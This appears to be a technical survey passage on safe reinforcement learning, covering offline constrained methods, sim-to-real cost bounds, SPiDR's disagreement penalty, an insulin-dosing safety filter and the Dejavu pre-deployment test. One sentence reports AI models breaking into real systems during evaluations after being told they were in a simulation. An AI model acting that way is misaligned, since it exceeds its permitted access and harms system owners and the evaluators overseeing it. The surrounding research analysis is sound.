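QPT, Hu and colleagues' method from September 2026, combines a network like CDT's with critics. It proposes several actions for different reward and cost targets, rejects those whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Hu and colleagues used a cost limit of 10 on every task. This is a harder test in Safety Gymnasium, where CDT's average cost was 2.73 with this limit, compared with 1.06 in OSRL. QPT's cost was at most 0.99 on all 38 tasks, but it earned negative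 rewards on both CarButton tasks (−0.15 and −0.33), so it complied there without doing anything useful. Hu and colleagues also selected configurations by their measured cost and reward.

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, changes its behaviour according to the estimated danger of the current state. During training, it pursues reward in states from which the agent can still avoid every violation, and elsewhere it tries only to reduce future violations. Once deployed, it considers a wide range of actions when its hazard critic predicts no danger, and only more typical ones near a predicted violation. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on every benchmark task they tested. But the hazard critic also learned from the log, so it could mistake an unfamiliar state for a safe one.

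The theorems behind B2R and QPT give little assurance over long episodes. For costs of at most 1 per step, Su and colleagues' theorem puts the probability that an episode complies at

$$1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2H}\Big)$$

or higher, where H is the number of steps, δ is a safety margin and σ bounds the average error in predicting each step's cost. Even with perfect predictions, a margin of 10 in a 1,000-step episode guarantees compliance only about 5% of the time. The actual rate may be far higher, but the theorem does not establish it. Su and colleagues add that a highly unfamiliar state can violate the assumption about prediction errors.

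Hu and colleagues' bound on excess cost contains a term that grows with the square of the episode length. If the system responds unexpectedly once in 1,000 steps and half of the logged episodes have the requested cost, the bound for a 1,000-step episode is at least 4,000 unsafe steps, four times the length of the episode.

### Where the benchmark stops

All of these results come from running policies in the same simulators that produced the data, so a simulated car has the same tyres, brakes and sensors in the test as in the log. A real machine wears out and its surroundings change, so last year's log may describe a slightly different system.

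The datasets are also more varied than most real logs, since they record many agents trained under many limits, and they include a great deal of unsafe behaviour. Episodes in the CarCircle2 dataset have a constraint cost of up to 400, five times the loosest limit in the tests. Collecting such a dataset on real cars would mean committing the violations that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

### Offline policies on real equipment

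*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two commercial sites. DeepMind and Google, working with the building-systems company Trane, trained an agent on operating data and let it control the cooling. The agent cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

The agent chose only among permitted settings and used learned predictions to reject those likely to push sensor readings out of range, so the team did not rely on a limit on average cost alone. This method resembles CPQ's filter with engineers' own rules added. The energy savings show that an agent trained offline can be useful on real equipment, but they do not measure violations, because a plant can also save energy by letting a building get too warm.

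Some agents continue learning after deployment, which brings back the problem of violations during training. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) studies robots that learn offline to handle objects and then improve by trial and error on real hardware. A failed trial may spill or break something, and a person then has to step in. The method also trains a safety critic and a recovery policy offline. When the critic predicts a failure during a trial, the recovery policy takes over. This greatly reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

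In their 2025 work on end-to-end safety, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues proposed a more cautious option, which keeps the trained policy fixed and adjusts only its targets. Like CDT, their policy takes reward and cost targets, but the cost it incurs may differ from the target. During deployment, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the cost that each target will lead to and how uncertain that prediction is. They then try only targets whose cost is very likely to stay within the limit.

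Suppose the cost limit ℓ is 10, and the policy averages a cost of 6 when its target is 4, and 8 when its target is 6. The model might predict a cost between 8.5 and 9.5 for a target of 7, and about 11 for a target of 9, so the operator can try 7 but not 9. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this search stays safe with high probability and finds nearly the best targets. Because it adjusts only a few numbers, it needs far less real experience than retraining the whole network. But it can choose only among behaviours the policy has already learned offline, so it will not help if none of them is both safe and useful.

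## Does a policy that is safe in simulation stay safe in the real world?

An agent in a simulator can try any action, unlike one learning from logged data, but the simulator's physics determines the results. If that physics is wrong, more training only reinforces the error.

A simulator also has to be separate from the real system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases where AI models broke into real systems after their testers had told them they were in a simulation. These cases happened during evaluations rather than training, but an agent learning by trial and error with a similar connection to real systems could do real damage.

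### Why small errors break limits

The best policy for a constrained problem often has a cost exactly at the limit. Suppose a warehouse robot makes more deliveries when it drives faster, but also bumps into more things. Training raises its speed until the simulated cost reaches the limit, ℓ = 5. If the simulator counts 10% too few bumps, the real robot's cost averages about 5.6, which breaks the limit. A 10% error in the number of deliveries would only make the robot somewhat less useful than expected.

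Training in simulation also favours behaviour whose cost the simulator underestimates, just as offline training favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a five-state world. In simulation, the shortest path to the goal passes through a state that the real robot cannot leave, so the policy learns to take that path and the deployed robot gets stuck. The robot in this example fails its task, but a simulator that omits a hazard could lead to a constraint violation in the same way.

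They also tested a real robot arm with a multi-fingered hand on eight tasks, such as grasping a bottle and pushing a ball into a goal. They started from a policy that imitated human demonstrations and tried to improve it in simulation.

| Method | Average success in simulation | Average success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained training | 61.8% | 17.8% |
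| Training with a penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Training small corrections to the imitation policy | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The imitation policy did better on the robot than in simulation because the simulated tests used more varied conditions. Unconstrained training greatly improved the success rate in simulation but more than halved it on the robot. In the ball task, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that relied on the simulator's contact physics.

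Yu and colleagues propose SCORE, which trains a second policy to steer the imitation policy towards the best actions it can already produce and to add small corrections. Like many offline methods, SCORE keeps the agent close to behaviour recorded on the real system. However, it has no cost limit, and some of the demonstrated actions may be unsafe.

### How much cost a simulator can hide

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a bound on how far a policy's real cost can exceed its simulated cost:

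$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step, and $\varepsilon_0$ measures how differently real and simulated episodes start. The quantity $\varepsilon_T$ measures how differently the real system and the simulator respond to an action, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Both use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

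With $c_{\max}=1$, γ = 0.99, ε₀ = 0 and $\varepsilon_T=0.001$, the discounted cost may rise by up to 9.9. A policy with a simulated cost of 5 could therefore have a real cost as high as 14.9. This is the worst case, in which every departure from the simulation leads to the maximum cost at every later step.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful, because total variation does not account for how far apart two outcomes are. If both systems are deterministic and the real robot always ends up a millimetre from its simulated position, $\varepsilon_T$ is 1. The bound then allows 9,900 units of extra cost, even though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

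As and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the size of the error:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s,a)\big]$$

The symbol ξ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator, so the first term is the average cost across all simulators. W is the Wasserstein distance, which here measures how far the simulated next states are from the real ones. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. If moving the robot by a metre changes its future cost by at most 2, a constant error of a millimetre adds no more than about 0.2. But L is much larger in a narrow aisle, where moving a few centimetres can make the robot hit a shelf.

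### Domain randomization

Engineers rarely know the exact friction of a floor or the exact weight of a load. Domain randomization therefore draws each simulator's values at random from a plausible range. The usual constrained version requires the average cost across these simulators to be at most ℓ.

A policy that meets a cost limit on average across simulations can still exceed it on the real system. Suppose a policy's costs on five simulated floors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15. The average is 5, which meets a limit of ℓ = 5, but on a real floor like the last one, the policy's cost would be three times the limit.

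A policy can also fail when every simulator is close to reality. In an example by As and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings a reward and a cost at every later step. Suppose the riskier action has a 51% chance of leading there in every simulator but a 52% chance in reality. If the limit equals the simulated cost of this action, the trained agent chooses it, and its real cost exceeds the limit by about 2%. The excess is small because the simulators' error is small, but adding more simulators with the same error does not remove it.

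Widening the range does not always solve the problem either. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle settings from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in steps to 0.1–0.9. The policy still broke its limit in a more realistic simulator.

### SPiDR: a charge for disagreement

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, makes domain randomization more pessimistic. At each training step, it gives the same state and action to several simulators with different parameters and compares their predicted next states. It then trains on a higher cost:

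$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

Here v is the variance of the predictions, summed over all components of the state, and λ is a fixed weight. Suppose a robot brakes hard, and two simulators predict that it stops after 1 metre while two others predict 1.4 metres. The variance is 0.04, so with λ = 5 the step's cost rises by 0.2, even if the robot hits nothing. At low speed, the predictions are nearly the same and the added cost is close to zero. The policy therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on the uncertain parameters.

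As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. On the Go1, a step was unsafe if any joint came too close to the end of its range. They trained the policies entirely in simulation and ran five trials of each on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it.

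SPiDR gave up little performance for this. On the car it earned more reward, because plain randomization produced faster policies that often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling. These results are encouraging, but they come from few trials, and a failure that occurs in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five trials.

As and colleagues also prove that SPiDR's policy will stay within the limit in the real world if the penalty is at least as large as the most that the simulators' errors could add to the bound. But nobody can measure those errors without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses disagreement among the simulators as a substitute.

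Another theorem relates disagreement to the true error, but it assumes that the real system is close to the average simulator, and it leaves an error term that adding simulators cannot remove. Suppose the simulators use different values for the floor's friction, but none includes a ramp near the loading dock. They may all predict nearly the same wrong position there, so the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero where the robot most needs it.

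An experiment by As and colleagues suggests that disagreement can still help when the simulators leave something out. They trained a race car in simple simulators that lacked tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics, then tested it in a simulator that included them. Of four methods, only SPiDR met the limit, probably because the simple simulators disagreed most about fast, hard driving, where tyre forces also matter most. The ramp has no such connection to friction, so this result does not show that SPiDR would handle the ramp.

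As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it over trials on the real system until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first trial is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which engineers have to judge from what they know about the simulator.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) instead proposes adjusting the agent's caution during deployment. The agent uses its first real experiences to estimate what kind of system it is controlling. It acts cautiously at first and accepts more risk as the estimate improves.

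### Unseen patients and a filter for unsafe actions

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. For each type of diabetes and age group, they used eight constrained algorithms to train agents on a single simulated patient, then tested the agents on patients with different physiology.

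The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. For seven of the eight algorithms, this share was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the unseen patients than on the training patients. With Constrained Policy Optimization, for example, it fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm performed badly on both groups. The researchers aimed for more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. On average, seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients, and none met either on the unseen ones.

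Training on a single patient is a severe test, and training on varied simulated patients might have narrowed the gap. But all the patients came from the same simulator, so the drop does not include the effect of any errors in the simulator's model of the human body.

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that checks the policy's recommendations at run time. A learned model, adjusted to the patient's recent data, forecasts glucose after each of the most likely recommendations. The filter lowers the probability of any recommendation whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. Because the clinical lower limit is 70 mg/dL, a forecast that passes the filter can be up to 10 mg/dL too high without glucose falling below the limit. A separate rule blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates if measured glucose falls below 60 mg/dL.

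For patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps, the filter increased time in range by 13.5 points with Constrained Policy Optimization and by 14.2 with a Lagrangian method. The gains were smaller in the other groups. For type 2 patients without pumps, the filter added 4.5 points with the same Lagrangian method, but glucose levels also became more variable, which carries health risks. The filter did little for the algorithm that performed badly from the start, because it can only choose among actions that the policy proposes.

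Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the filter approves is unlikely to cause dangerously low glucose if the forecast error rarely exceeds the margin. An unannounced meal or acute stress could break that assumption. The filter also only makes rejected actions less likely, so the agent may still take actions the theorem does not cover. The safety critic in *Failure-Aware RL* similarly depends on predicting failures.

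### Dejavu: testing a policy before it acts

Tangri and Calliess propose Dejavu, a test that engineers can run before deploying a policy trained in simulation. It requires a safe policy that is already running on the real system, and uses data from that policy to decide whether the new one may replace it.

Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost by importance weighting:

$$X=\sum_t\gamma^t\,c_t\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\,|\,s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\,|\,s_i)}$$

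Suppose the current policy takes a shortcut in 20% of episodes, and each shortcut causes 10 bumps. If a candidate policy takes the shortcut in 40% of episodes but is otherwise identical, those episodes get a weight of 2. If no other episodes contain bumps, the weighted average is 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4 bumps per episode, which is the candidate's true average. COptiDICE has to learn its weights, whereas Dejavu can calculate them exactly because both policies give the probability of every action.

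This works only if the current policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. A conventional controller that always chooses the same action in a given state would therefore provide no data on the alternatives.

The weights can also become very large. If the candidate is 10% more likely to take each of 100 logged actions, the episode's weight is almost 14,000. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalize candidates for departing from the current policy and cap each weight at about 2.7.

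Like COptiDICE, Dejavu uses an upper bound on the cost to guard against data that makes a candidate look safe by luck. It finds this upper confidence bound through an imaginary game in which a bettor wagers that the candidate's true cost is below some value m. If the true cost is m or more, the game does not favour the bettor, and the probability of ever multiplying the stake by 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, multiplying the stake by 20 is therefore strong evidence that the cost is below m. Dejavu approves the candidate once this evidence rules out every cost above ℓ. Because α limits the probability of error over the whole game, operators can check the result after every batch of data and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

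The simulator's quality does not affect this guarantee, because the test uses only data from the real system. A poor simulator produces more candidates that fail or need a lot of data to pass.

A system that receives many updates needs many tests, and each could approve an unsafe policy by mistake. With a 5% risk per test, the risks would add up to 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu instead divides a fixed error budget, 7.5% in the experiments, across all future updates. The first round of tests gets half of the budget, the round after the first replacement gets a sixth, the next gets a twelfth, and so on. When a candidate passes, its allowance carries over to the next round. Including a 2.5% risk that the initial policy was unsafe, the chance that any deployed policy ever exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

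Tangri and Calliess tested the methods with 20 random seeds on each of three tasks: running under a speed limit, reaching goals among hazards, and crossing a frozen lake. Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three and earned more reward than the other methods that complied. Constrained Policy Optimization, which trained directly on the target system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. An older certification method complied but barely improved its policy. SPiDR also complied but needed a separately tuned λ for each task.

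The guarantee assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, but in these experiments it did. The average weight would be 1 without the cap, but was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, which could make an unsafe candidate look safe. If the average were 0.80 at every step of the running task, the cap could hide a discounted cost of up to about 20, four times the limit. The deployed policies did much better than this worst case, but the stated probabilities do not strictly apply to them.

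Dejavu also needs a lot of data. On the running task, it used an average of 9.6 million steps from the target system, or about 9,600 episodes. A warehouse robot with ten-minute episodes would have to run nonstop for more than two months to collect that many.

The "production" systems in these experiments were simulators with altered physics, such as stronger motors and less damping. The guarantee requires the physics to stay fixed, as it did throughout each run, but a real robot would wear over those two months.
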